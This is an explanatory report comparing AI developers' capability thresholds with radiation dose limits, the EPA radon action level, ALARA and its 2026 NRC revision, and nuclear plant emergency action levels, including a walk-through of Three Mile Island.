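# Capability Thresholds for AI Compared with Radiation Dose Limits and Emergency Action Levels

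## What an action level is and what a capability threshold is

An action level is a value set in advance. When a measurement reaches it, people are to take a specified protective step. The term comes from radiation protection, where a homeowner might call a repair firm because of a detector reading. A capability threshold is a description of a dangerous ability in an AI model, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The developer promises to add stronger safeguards once a model has that ability, or to halt if the developer can't add them. AI companies drew on practices in nuclear energy and other high-risk industries when they wrote these promises, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

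### Dose and the sievert

In *Radiation Protection*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines a dose as the amount of radiation energy the body absorbs. The same amount of energy can do different amounts of harm, because some kinds of radiation injure tissue more than others and some organs are more sensitive. Radiation protection therefore uses the sievert (Sv), a unit weighted for harm. Most doses people receive are a few thousandths of a sievert or less, so they are usually given in millisieverts (mSv). Older American documents use the rem; 1 Sv is 100 rem, and 1 mSv is 100 millirem.

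The average American receives about 6.2 mSv a year, according to *Doses in Our Daily Lives* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants. Half of that comes from nature, mostly from radon in the air, and nearly all the rest comes from medicine. The British government's *Ionising radiation* (2011), as revised in September 2026, puts the average in the United Kingdom at 2.6 mSv. A chest X-ray gives 0.02 mSv for one view and about 0.1 mSv for two, according to the MSD Manuals, a medical reference work. An hour of air travel adds between 0.001 and 0.014 mSv. A full-body CT scan gives 10 mSv by the NRC's figures, which is more than the average American receives in a year and a half.

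### Four kinds of radiation number

The strictest kind is the dose limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety glossary defines it as a dose to individuals that "is not to be exceeded" in planned situations, meaning the normal running of regulated activities. The glossary reserves the word "limit" for numbers that can bring a legal sanction if exceeded. Japan's Ministry of the Environment gives the Japanese limits as 1 mSv a year for the public and 100 mSv over five years for radiation workers. The public limit is smaller than the dose most people get from nature because it counts only regulated sources.

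In an accident, Japan sets the dose limits aside and uses a reference level, which it picks from a range of 20 to 100 mSv a year for the public. The ministry explains in *Optimization of Radiological Protection Using Reference Levels* that the first task in an emergency is to prevent serious physical injury of a kind that normal operation never causes, and the second is to reduce the risk of cancer later in life. Under the IAEA's definition, plans should not allow people to receive more than the reference level, and planners should keep reducing doses below it. Planners use the level as a guide, and it is not a legal ceiling. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the expert body whose recommendations Japan adopted, says in ICRPaedia's *Reference level* (2019) that the level's purpose is to identify the exposures that most need attention.

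Doses have to be calculated, which makes them awkward to use in a hurry. An action level is a value that an instrument can show and that triggers a particular step. The IAEA calls the version used in emergencies an "operational intervention level", and responders apply it "immediately and directly (without further assessment)". The radon level described below is an action level used in ordinary life.

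An emergency action level is a condition, written down beforehand, that determines which class of emergency a nuclear plant is in. Unlike an action level, it leads to an emergency declaration. The condition can be an instrument reading, the state of a piece of equipment, or an observable event, such as the IAEA's example of a fire.

### A worked example: radon at 4 picocuries per litre

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of soil and rock into buildings. It is the second leading cause of lung cancer after smoking, as Krop, Bowles and colleagues (2025) note in *Analysis of Benefits and Costs of Radon Reduction Strategies*, a study for the EPA. A home test measures how much radon is in the air, not the dose people receive. The result is given in picocuries per litre (pCi/L), a measure of how often radon atoms decay in each litre of air. The EPA recommends that people fix any home at 4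 pCi/L or more, which is about nine decays a minute per litre.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes the procedure in *Testing for Radon in Your Home*. The householder places a small device on the lowest level of the home, in the middle of the room and three feet off the ground. A short-term test runs for 2 to 90 days, while a long-term test runs for more than 90 days and shows the year-round average. If a short-term result is above 4 picocuries per liter, the householder takes a second test, and averages the two results if both tests were short-term. If that average or any long-term result is 4 or higher, the householder hires a licensed professional, who usually installs a pipe and fan to draw the gas from under the building and release it near the roofline. Krop and colleagues put the cost at $1,826 to install and $206 a year to run. The householder tests again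 a few months later.

Radon readings close to the action level are uncertain. The EPA's *Citizen's Guide to Radon* says that if two short tests average 4.1, there is about a 50% chance that the year-round average is below 4. The guide adds that even a level below 4 carries some risk, so a repair would still help.

The EPA chose 4 pCi/L in 1986, based on what Krop and colleagues call the best data and technology available at the time. Maine CDC's *FAQs About Radon in Air* calls it a "technology based action level". The figure reflected both the harm radon does to lungs and how far repairs could reduce it. Repairs have since improved, and most homes can now get to 2 pCi/L or below. Levels below 4 pCi/L still carry risk. The EPA assumes that risk rises in proportion to exposure, which is known as the linear no-threshold model. In the EPA risk table that the State of Oregon reprints, about 62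 of every 1,000 smokers who spend a lifetime at 4 pCi/L could get lung cancer, compared with about 32 of every 1,000 at 2 pCi/L. A house at 3.9 pCi/L has three times the radon of the average American home, which is at 1.3, but the EPA advises its owner only to "consider" a repair, as it does for any home between 2 and 4.

Krop and colleagues estimated the effect of a lower action level by modelling a programme that tests 2 million existing homes and repairs 85% of those above the level.

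| Action level (pCi/L) | Lung cancer deaths avoided | Cost ($ billion) | Benefit ($ billion) | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5,113 | 1.4 | 14.4 | $10.08 |
| 2.7 | 7,160 | 3.0 | 20.2 | $6.79 |
| 2.0 | 8,436 | 4.4 | 23.8 | $5.42 |

The return per dollar falls because the extra homes start with less radon to remove. But lowering the action level from 4.0 to 2.7 still brings about $3.60 of benefit for each extra dollar spent, and lowering it further to 2.0 brings about $2.60. On these figures the case for a lower level is good, but the EPA has no proposal to lower it. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended in 2009 that countries aim for 2.7 and go no higher than 8.1. In its published response, the EPA said it already advises people to consider repairs from 2 upwards. It also cited the WHO's advice that countries should first get more homes tested and fixed,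 which could save many more lives than changing the level.

### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that helped originate the idea. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

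The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* distinguishes three main types of threshold. One is the compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training, which European laws have set at 10^25 operations and American laws at 10^26. Computation is easy to count, and models trained with more of it have so far been more capable. But it is an imperfect measure of danger, because a small, efficient model can be dangerous and a large one can be harmless. The Forum would use compute thresholds only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

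A capability threshold describes abilities that, without safeguards, may make a model an unacceptable risk to society. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, is a typical example. A model reaches it if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This definition has no number, so somebody has to judge from test results whether a model meets it. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for now because they leave room for judgement while the science of testing is young. A developer can also set an alert threshold, a test result somewhat below the capability threshold, as an early warning.

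A risk threshold is an explicit limit on the harm that people will accept, usually stated as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk threshold is the most direct of the three types because it concerns the harm itself, but it is also the hardest to apply to AI, which lacks aviation's long record of failures for estimating the probability. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise, and they are the most common type in practice.

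A developer can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold if the added safeguards are adequate. The Forum's 2025 report describes two decisions. The developer first decides whether the model could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards. If it could, the developer then decides whether the safeguards it has added make release, or further training, acceptable.

Both decisions depend on what the developer compares the model with. OpenAI's biological threshold is based on how much the model adds to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's initial assessments, as the Forum described them in June 2025, used a fixed baseline of 2023. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared a model with whatever else was available at the time. A fixed baseline keeps the standard steady but can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful. A moving baseline allows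 what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add a little danger and none crosses a threshold.

### Why commit in advance

People are often in a poor position to decide how much danger to accept when the question comes up. A homeowner may get the radon result in the middle of a sale, a reactor crew may be frightened or at the end of a night shift, and an AI company may have a finished model, a launch date and a competitor. Setting a number in advance settles how much danger is too much before money, fear or fatigue can influence the answer. People then only have to determine whether the reading has reached that number.

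Setting criteria in advance also allows a faster response. For urgent protective measures, ICRPaedia's *ICRP Publication 109* recommends "easily identifiable 'triggers'", and a draft safety guide from the IAEA repeats the requirement that emergency arrangements include criteria set in advance. In AI, the time pressure comes earlier because safeguards against biological or cyber misuse can take a long time to build. A threshold published early gives the developer a reason to start building them and gives outsiders a standard to hold the developer to. The Forum warns that without one, decisions about safety may become "more ad hoc".

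The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) acknowledges that advance commitment has limits. Real emergencies are unpredictable, so planners cannot know exactly which protective measures they will need and have to adapt as events unfold. A number set in advance is therefore more useful for deciding when to act than for deciding how. Capability thresholds are also difficult to write because they often describe abilities that no model yet has, and may describe them badly. Developers need some way to correct a threshold, but a developer that can rewrite it on the day a model crosses it has made hardly any commitment.

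### Six questions for every threshold

The same questions apply to a radon level, a reactor alarm and an AI company's policy.

1. What does the test measure? It is rarely the harm itself. Radon in the air stands in for dose to the lungs, which stands in for the chance of cancer.
2. Who does the measuring? For radon it is the householder or a hired tester. The EPA recommends a qualified tester when a home is for sale, which is when the owner has most to gain from a low reading.
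3. What does the number rest on? The basis may be evidence of harm, the reach of current equipment, cost, or the judgement of whoever wrote it down.
4. What must follow when a reading crosses it? The EPA only recommends a radon repair, whereas a dose limit has the law behind it.
5. What did follow? Krop and colleagues could find no data on how many owners fix a home that tests above 4 pCi/L. The 85% in their model is an assumption.
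6. Who may change the number? The EPA set the radon level. Congress, in the statute that OpenJurist publishes as *15 USC 2663*, told the agency to describe a series of action levels in its public guide, with the health risk at each.

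## Radiation dose limits and how they were derived

Dose limits bind anyone licensed to use radioactive material, such as a nuclear plant or a hospital. The ICRP recommends that a radiation worker receive no more than 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The United States allows workers 50 mSv every year. Both set the limit for members of the public at 1 mSv a year.

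### How the worker limits came about

The NRC, reviewing the history in a July 2026 rule proposal, says American limits before 1991 came from "implicit judgements on health effects" rather than a calculation of risk. Regulators capped workers' exposure to radiation from outside the body and, separately, their intake of each radioactive substance.

In 1977, the ICRP's Publication 26 changed how dose limits were derived by dividing the harms of radiation into two kinds. Tissue effects, such as skin damage, appear only above a certain dose, so a limit set below that dose prevents them entirely. Cancer is a stochastic effect, meaning that a larger dose makes it more likely but no more severe. If no dose is free of cancer risk, a limit can only reduce the risk to a level that somebody has decided to accept. Publication 26 also introduced the effective dose, which combines exposure from inside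 and outside the body into one figure, weighted by organ and by type of radiation, so that regulators could attach a risk to it.

Limits for tissue effects also depend on evidence that can change. To prevent cataracts, American rules limit the dose to the lens of the eye to 150 mSv a year. The ICRP now puts the threshold for lens damage at about 500 mSv, and some research suggests that cataracts may have no threshold at all. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), which Congress chartered to advise on radiation, has recommended cutting the lens limit to 50 mSv. The NRC considers the findings preliminary and is leaving the limit unchanged.

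In 1990, the ICRP's Publication 60 lowered the recommended worker limit from 50 mSv a year to the present average of 20 mSv a year. The NRC, which was rewriting its own rules at the time, adopted the ICRP's new limit for the public but kept 50 mSv for workers, citing its regulatory experience. The ICRP left both its limits unchanged when it last revised its general recommendations, in Publication 103 (2007).

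Since then people have tried both to lower and to raise the American worker limit. NRC staff wanted to start work toward a lower one, but the commissioners refused in 2012. Three petitions in 2015 asked the NRC to double the limit to 100 mSv and to give the public the same limit as workers. The petitioners argued that small doses of radiation are good for people, an idea known as hormesis. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis and no authoritative scientific body that supported it as a basis for regulation.

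### From a dose to a lifetime risk

A dose becomes a risk by one multiplication:

added lifetime risk of fatal cancer = total dose × risk coefficient

The NRC uses a fatal cancer risk coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per rem, which means that a dose of 1 Sv adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The coefficient comes from a 2018 NCRP report that largely agrees with ICRP Publication 103. The NRC calls it widely accepted and probably cautious.

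A worker who receives 20 mSv a year for 40 years accumulates 800 mSv, or 0.8 Sv. At 5% per Sv, this adds a 4% risk of dying of cancer, or 1 in 25. A member of the public who receives 1 mSv in one year has an added risk of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. About 20% of Americans die of cancer, so the worker's risk rises from 20% to 24%, and the member of the public's to 20.005%.

| Exposure | Total dose (mSv) | Added risk of fatal cancer |
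|---|---|---|
| Public, 1 mSv for one year | 1 | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |
| Public, 1 mSv a year for 70 years | 70 | 0.35% (1 in 286) |
| Worker, 5 mSv a year for 40 years | 200 | 1% (1 in 100) |
| Worker, 20 mSv a year for 40 years | 800 | 4% (1 in 25) |
| Worker, 50 mSv a year for 40 years | 2,000 | 10% (1 in 10) |

To judge whether 4% is too much, the regulator also needs a level of acceptable risk, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a risk threshold when discussing AI. In 1991 the NRC took most of its new system from Publication 26. It set the worker limit so that the chance of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the chance of being killed on the job in industries without radiation.

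Other comparisons imply a much stricter limit. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, compares the worker limit with American rules for other workplace carcinogens. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) treats one death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health advises employers to reduce any exposure that adds more than one cancer per 10,000 workers. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Pappas that a career at 50 mSv a year would add 20 percentage points to a worker's risk of cancer. That is twice the figure in the table, though the table counts only deaths. On either figure, a worker who received the full American limit every year would run a risk at least a hundred times the level OSHA calls significant.

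The NRC reports that workers' doses rarely come near even a small fraction of the limit, and it credits plants' efforts to reduce doses below the limit. But a worker who received a tenth of the limit every year for 40 years would still have an added risk of 1%, ten times the safety administration's level. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping doses far below the limit, which serves as a backstop.

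Only part of this derivation is based on measurement. Epidemiologists have counted cancer deaths among atomic bomb survivors and other exposed groups, and those counts determine the coefficient at high doses. Applying the same coefficient to the few millisieverts that a worker receives in a year is an assumption. Regulators also have to choose what risk to accept and what kind of work to compare it with. New data can change the coefficient, and if it doubled, a regulator would have to halve the limit to keep the risk constant. But data cannot determine what risk is acceptable, and the NRC kept 50 mSv even though it knew the ICRP's case for 20 mSv.

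### The linear no-threshold model

The assumption about small doses is the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and is zero only at zero dose. The EPA also uses this model for radon. The NRC adopted it in 1991 as a matter of policy, saying that radiation clearly causes cancer at high doses but that effects at very low doses were "not firmly established".

The best evidence for a linear relationship between dose and risk comes from the atomic bomb survivors. In Publication 103, which the NRC quotes at length, the ICRP says their risk of dying from a solid cancer is proportional to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. At a few tens of mSv, the ICRP considers it generally impossible to tell from such studies alone whether the risk is higher.

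If 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv, the model predicts 5 extra cancer deaths. About 2,000 of them will die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily move that total by 40 in either direction. Differences in smoking or diet could move it further.

Critics of the model say its straight line ignores that cells repair broken DNA and may adapt to small doses. Radiation scientists often reduce the slope of the line at low doses to allow for this, but they choose the size of the reduction by judgement. The NRC says the margins of error at low doses include the possibility of no effect. The American Institute of Physics reported that at a public NRC meeting in July 2025, some speakers called the model inappropriate for low doses and others said recent science continues to support it.

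Defenders also argue from biology. NRC staff wrote in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if DNA repair worked perfectly at low doses, or if a single track of radiation could do no harm. They thought both unlikely, because the body's defences against tumours are efficient but can fail. Studies of nuclear workers also matter because workers receive small doses over many years, while the bomb survivors received theirs at once. Pappas notes that large recent studies of workers suggest that low doses raise the risk of cancer.

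Critics of the model mostly argue that the risk at low doses is hard to detect, which is weaker than evidence that there is no risk. A 2020 analysis of data on doses of 100 mSv or less, which the NRC cites, concluded that if a threshold exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv. That is a fifth of the annual limit for American workers. Even a proven threshold at that level would not make the worker limit safe, though it would make the public limit look very cautious.

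### Why the model leads to ALARA

If every dose carries some risk, a worker who receives 40 mSv is still at risk under a 50 mSv limit, and any reduction in dose does some good. But eliminating the last of the dose could cost an unlimited amount. Radiation protection therefore requires doses to be as low as reasonably achievable, or ALARA. The ICRP asked for doses "as low as practicable" in 1959, later changed the wording to "reasonably achievable", and now calls the process optimisation.

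The NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars when judging whether a further reduction in dose is worth its cost. A person-rem is 10 mSv received by one person, or 1 mSv received by each of ten. At a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person-rem, the NRC's figure comes to about $10 million per death avoided. Suppose a plant could install shielding for $50,000 that would spare ten workers 5 mSv each. The shielding would avoid 5 person-rem, worth $26,000, so by this test the plant could reasonably leave it out.

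According to the NRC, the amount that plant operators will pay to avoid a person-rem varies widely and is generally well above $5,200. The agency says operators gradually came to be expected to use any available means of cutting a dose, however little it achieved. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, likewise told Pappas that "the 'reasonable' part got lost."

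### The American revision of 2025 and 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025, with the aim of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The order told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits". Under a purely determinate system, an operator whose doses were below the limit would not have to reduce them further. The American Nuclear Society's *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it* recounts how the Department of Energy acted before the NRC, dropping ALARA from its own rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement.

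The NRC's proposal, published on July 15, 2026, keeps the linear model because the agency found "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". It also rejects a purely determinate system for cancer, since nobody has established a dose below which radiation causes none. However, it removes ALARA from the regulations and replaces it with a "graded approach to dose management", in which certain doses below the limit would trigger specific duties. This would build on steps such as the existing requirements to train workers expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year and individually monitor those expected to receive more than 5 mSv. For the public, planned guidance would let operators ignore projected doses below 0.25 mSv a year and apply a cost-benefit test to doses above that.

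The general limits would stay at 50 mSv and 1 mSv, but several of the rules around them would loosen.

| Rule | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, normal yearly limit | 50 mSv | 50 mSv |
| Worker, most in one year with advance approval | 100 mSv, with a lifetime cap on the extra dose | 100 mSv, if the five-year total stays within 250 mSv |
| Public, normal yearly limit | 1 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Public, highest yearly limit an operator may request | 5 mSv | No fixed ceiling |
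| Caregiver of a hospital patient | 5 mSv, or more by exemption | 20 mSv per course of treatment |
| Yearly dose to the public from a site's releases to air | 0.1 mSv | 0.25 mSv |

The present route to 100 mSv requires the operator to establish a worker's lifetime dose history, and no operator has used it since the NRC created it in 1991. The new route, which the NRC designed to be less of a burden, would require the dose history for only the current year and the previous four. A worker who had received little in the previous four years could receive 100 mSv in the fifth, which is as much as the ICRP would allow over all five years. The NRC reasons that the yearly limit is part of an acceptable lifetime dose, so a worker can safely use in one year what was left over from earlier ones. The new route would exclude minors and pregnant women who have declared their pregnancy.

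In ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency is "just removing the ambiguity" with its proposal. He expects little change at existing large reactors, but thinks companies designing small new ones could work faster if they knew exactly what the rules required. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, calls ALARA a "moving target". The industry's trade association says plants will keep reducing doses. They have a financial reason to do so, because work in areas of higher radiation is slower and more expensive.

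Opponents doubt that doses will stay low without a duty to lower them. Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering programme at Kansas State University, told Pappas that public doses are now well below 0.25 mSv a year but that he was not sure they would stay there. The current ALARA objective for radioactive wastewater from a power plant is a public dose of 0.03 mSv a year or less. Under the proposal, the plant would have to act only at 0.25 mSv. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), written for a group of former EPA staff, calls the changes "deeply flawed" and says the NRC should redo or abandon them.

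By the NRC's coefficient, a lifetime at 0.25 mSv a year adds about 0.09 percentage points to a person's 20% risk of dying of cancer, compared with about 0.04 at 0.1 mSv. The risk to any one neighbour of a plant is small either way, and so are the expected savings. The NRC estimates them at $9.53 million a year for the whole industry, while Pappas notes that a single plant can cost more than $30 billion. The complaint that ALARA lacks a stopping point is fair, but the NRC could have used its existing $5,200 test to set one without removing the principle. The agency says it considered simply clarifying ALARA and concluded that this would not solve the problem for long. Its case for the wider exceptions is weaker, because it could set a clearer stopping point below the limit without creating new ways to exceed it.

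The public had 45 days to comment, until August 31, and Nieh (2026) refused Senator Patty Murray's request for more time. The signatories of a September 18 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) told Nieh they were "particularly concerned" about the radiation proposal and gave the NRC 15 days to justify its wider revision of nuclear rules. In July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the NRC's rulemaking, listed December 31, 2026 as the expected date of the final rule. By September it had changed the date to February 17, 2027. On that schedule, ALARA remains in the NRC's regulations in December 2026.

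## Emergency action levels at American nuclear power plants

Dose limits apply while a plant runs normally. Each American nuclear plant also has its own list of emergency action levels for accidents. The NRC began requiring a standard scheme of levels after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators took nearly three hours to declare an emergency.

### Three Mile Island

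On March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island was running at 97% power. At 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., a pump supplying water to the steam generators stopped, according to the President's Commission report reprinted in Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but valves failed and the core overheated, according to Atomic Archive's *Three Mile Island*.

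Cooling water leaked through a valve for about two hours. According to History Hit's *Three Mile Island*, an operator arriving for his shift at about 6:00 noticed the valve's odd temperature and stopped the leak with a backup valve. By then, more than 100,000 litres had escaped and the fuel was already damaged. Radiation alarms went off at 6:45. The operators declared a site emergency at 6:56 according to History Hit, or at 6:50 according to NIRS, which campaigns against nuclear power. The news reached the NRC's regional office at 7:45 or 7:50, and its headquarters at 8:00.

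The radiation alarms were a poor first warning because they sounded only after the fuel had failed. The control room operators also had more information than they could handle. NIRS reports that the alarm printer fell an hour behind, and that an operator lost almost all the data from a 90-minute period by clearing the backlog.

### The rules that followed

The NRC issued its first guidance on emergency action levels later that year. In August 1980 it published a final rule, *Emergency Planning*, which tightened the requirements for emergency plans. Under section 50.47 of the federal nuclear regulations, the NRC may not issue a first operating licence for a power reactor without "reasonable assurance" that adequate protective measures can and will be taken in an emergency. The section contains 16 planning standards, one of which requires a standard scheme of emergency classes and action levels.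 Appendix E to Part 50 of the regulations requires the levels to be based on conditions and instruments inside the plant as well as radiation monitoring.

The NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) jointly published the details in November 1980 in NUREG-0654. It listed the conditions that belong in each emergency class and left each plant to work out the matching instrument readings. The industry has since taken over most of the drafting. The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) lists a series of industry guides that the agency has endorsed since 1992. The current one is NEI 99-01, written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. A plant may use another method if it shows the NRC that the method meets the regulations.

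### How a declaration works

The 2012 edition of NEI's guide, *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, describes four classes of emergency. The upper classes refer to the EPA's protective action guides, which are the projected doses at which officials should consider evacuating people or telling them to shelter.

| Class | State of the plant | What the declaration sets in motion |
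|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be slipping, but no release needs an outside response | Staff come to readiness and notify the authorities |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially or may do so; any release is a small fraction of the EPA guides | Emergency staff stand ready, and the authorities receive current plant data |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will; doses beyond the site should stay below the guides | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff report for duty |
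| General Emergency | The core is badly damaged or soon will be, and containment may fail; doses beyond the site may exceed the guides | Officials begin planned protection of the public |

Each class has a set of initiating conditions, which describe in general terms what has gone wrong, such as "loss of all offsite power for 15 minutes or longer". The emergency action level is the specific, observable sign that a particular plant has met the condition, such as the loss of power to named electrical equipment. Some levels apply only in certain operating modes, because a reactor that is cold and open for refuelling has different instruments and hazards from one at full power.

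Suppose that at 2:00 a.m. the instruments show that a running reactor has reached the emergency action level for an Alert. Federal rules give the crew 15 minutes, until 2:15, to assess the readings and declare the Alert. The plant must then be able to notify state and local governments within another 15 minutes, by 2:30. Those governments must be able to decide promptly whether to alert the public by siren, phone, radio or television. At Three Mile Island, the operators took almost three hours to declare an emergency, and the NRC did not learn of it for nearly another hour.

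A General Emergency brings the strongest response. Under present rules, officials promptly start protective measures within about 10 miles of the plant, according to the NRC's 2026 rule proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The plant recommends measures to them, using its prepared estimates of how long an evacuation would take. Officials plan these measures beforehand and can extend them beyond 10 miles if necessary.

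### The ladder from 10 to 1,000 millirem

One set of levels depends on the dose that a person at or beyond the site boundary would receive from a release. The plant declares an Alert if the projected dose is above 10 millirem (0.1 mSv), a Site Area Emergency above 100 millirem (1 mSv), and a General Emergency above 1,000 millirem (10 mSv). Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid, so the guide has separate levels for the thyroid dose, at 50, 500 and 5,000 millirem.

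The numbers come from the EPA's protective action guides, which give a range of 1 to 5 rem (10 to 50 mSv), projected over four days, for the early phase of an accident. The General Emergency level is 1 rem, the bottom of that range, and the two lower levels are 10% and 1% of that dose. The lower levels give warning before the dose at which officials would move people, much as alert thresholds are meant to give early warning about AI models.

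All three doses are small in medical terms. The Alert dose is roughly that of a two-view chest X-ray, the Site Area Emergency dose matches the public's annual dose limit, and the General Emergency dose is comparable to that of a full-body CT scan. By the NRC's risk coefficient, even the highest dose adds only 1 in 2,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer.

The EPA does not set its guides as low as possible because evacuation is also dangerous. NEI notes that overestimating a threat can cause harm, and the NRC says officials should reserve prompt, automatic evacuation for the most severe accidents. Japanese officials also had to weigh the dangers of evacuation against those of radiation in 2011.

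Plant staff can determine the dose in three ways. The fastest is to read a radiation monitor on a vent or stack. Engineers have calculated in advance which reading matches each dose, using assumptions about the escaping material and the weather. The second is a dose assessment, which uses the actual weather and plant conditions. The third is a field survey, in which staff measure radiation outside the plant.

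These methods can disagree. Suppose a monitor stays above its Site Area Emergency reading for 15 minutes, but a strong wind is dispersing the release and the dose assessment projects only 40 millirem at the boundary. According to NEI's (2024) summary of changes to the guide, the crew should go by the assessment, so the release counts as an Alert. If the assessment is not ready, the crew uses the monitor reading and declares a Site Area Emergency. The crew can therefore decide quickly on rough information and still use a better estimate when it has one.

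### Levels reached before any release

Many emergency action levels depend on the state of the plant, because officials would lose time to prepare if the plant waited for a dose at its boundary. These levels depend particularly on three barriers that keep radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system (the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water), and the containment around the reactor. Any one of these barriers, if intact, prevents a significant release.

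The guide uses readings such as temperature, pressure and water level to classify a barrier as lost or potentially lost. The table lists the barrier levels alongside those for electrical power, which a plant needs to run its normal cooling pumps.

| Class | Barriers | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | No barrier level | All offsite power lost for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Cladding or coolant system lost or potentially lost | One remaining source for 15 minutes |
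| Site Area Emergency | Any two lost or potentially lost | All alternating current lost for 15 minutes |
| General Emergency | Two lost, and the third lost or potentially lost | All alternating current lost and core cooling inadequate |

A loss of power can put a plant in a General Emergency, the highest level, before any radioactive material has escaped. NEI ranked power failures this high because risk studies of several plants found that a long loss of power contributed heavily to the risk of core damage, and it wanted to give state and local officials as much time as possible. It also did not consider an intact containment enough to avoid a General Emergency after severe core damage, because nobody can reliably predict whether the containment will hold.

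Some levels depend on an event instead of a reading. An attack inside a plant's protected area is a Site Area Emergency. Other levels required new instruments. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to install reliable water-level gauges in their used-fuel pools, and NEI then added levels that use the gauges. If the water falls to about the top of the fuel racks, the plant declares a Site Area Emergency. If staff cannot bring the water back to that height within 60 minutes, the plant declares a General Emergency.

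Under the 2024 edition of the guide, the Three Mile Island crew would have had to declare an emergency well before the radiation alarms sounded. In a reactor of that type, the coolant barrier now counts as lost once the cooling water reaches its boiling point. That alone requires an Alert, and damage to the fuel cladding would have raised it to at least a Site Area Emergency. The crew would not have needed to find the leaking valve, but they would still have had to read the temperature and pressure correctly and compare them with the guide's list.

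### Where judgement comes in

No list can cover every accident, so each of the four classes has one level based on judgement. The shift manager or emergency director, who is in charge of the response, declares that class if they judge that conditions not on the list warrant it. The barrier tables have a similar entry, so the director can count a barrier as lost without a matching instrument reading.

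Emergency action levels that look objective can also depend on judgement. Before 2024, one General Emergency level for a shut-down reactor required the crew to judge whether changes in tank or drain levels were large enough to suggest that the fuel was uncovered. NEI replaced it with one based on an extended loss of the ability to remove heat, partly to reduce reliance on such judgements. The 2024 edition also drops a row of "other indications" from the barrier tables because plants seldom used it, but keeps the director's judgement.

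This lets the director declare an emergency that is not on the list. It helps less in an accident like Three Mile Island, where the crew did not understand for two hours what was happening. A director who has misread an accident is likely to misjudge its emergency class too, so the plant then depends on its fixed levels.

### How well the levels work

The 2024 revision is useful evidence of how the levels perform, because NEI gives a reason for each change and often cites operating experience. Staff could not assess several of the levels in time. One required an Alert if a sample of liquid waste showed that a release could give someone more than 10 millirem. Staff would probably have had to collect the sample outdoors, take it to a laboratory and analyse it, which could take several hours, but the regulations allow 15 minutes. NEI attributes the mistake to "insufficient vetting" of the 2012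 edition, and the level stayed in the guide for 12 years. The danger was probably small, since NEI says a release that large would almost certainly have met another level first.

Other levels depended on instruments that some plants did not have. One Site Area Emergency level for pressurized water reactors, the most common American type, used the height of the water in the reactor's pipes during a shutdown. At many sites the temporary gauges could not read that low or became unreliable near the bottom of their range. Under the 2012 guide, those plants were to omit the level and rely on another. The new version uses a loss of cooling flow for more than 30 minutes, which operators can see in the control room.

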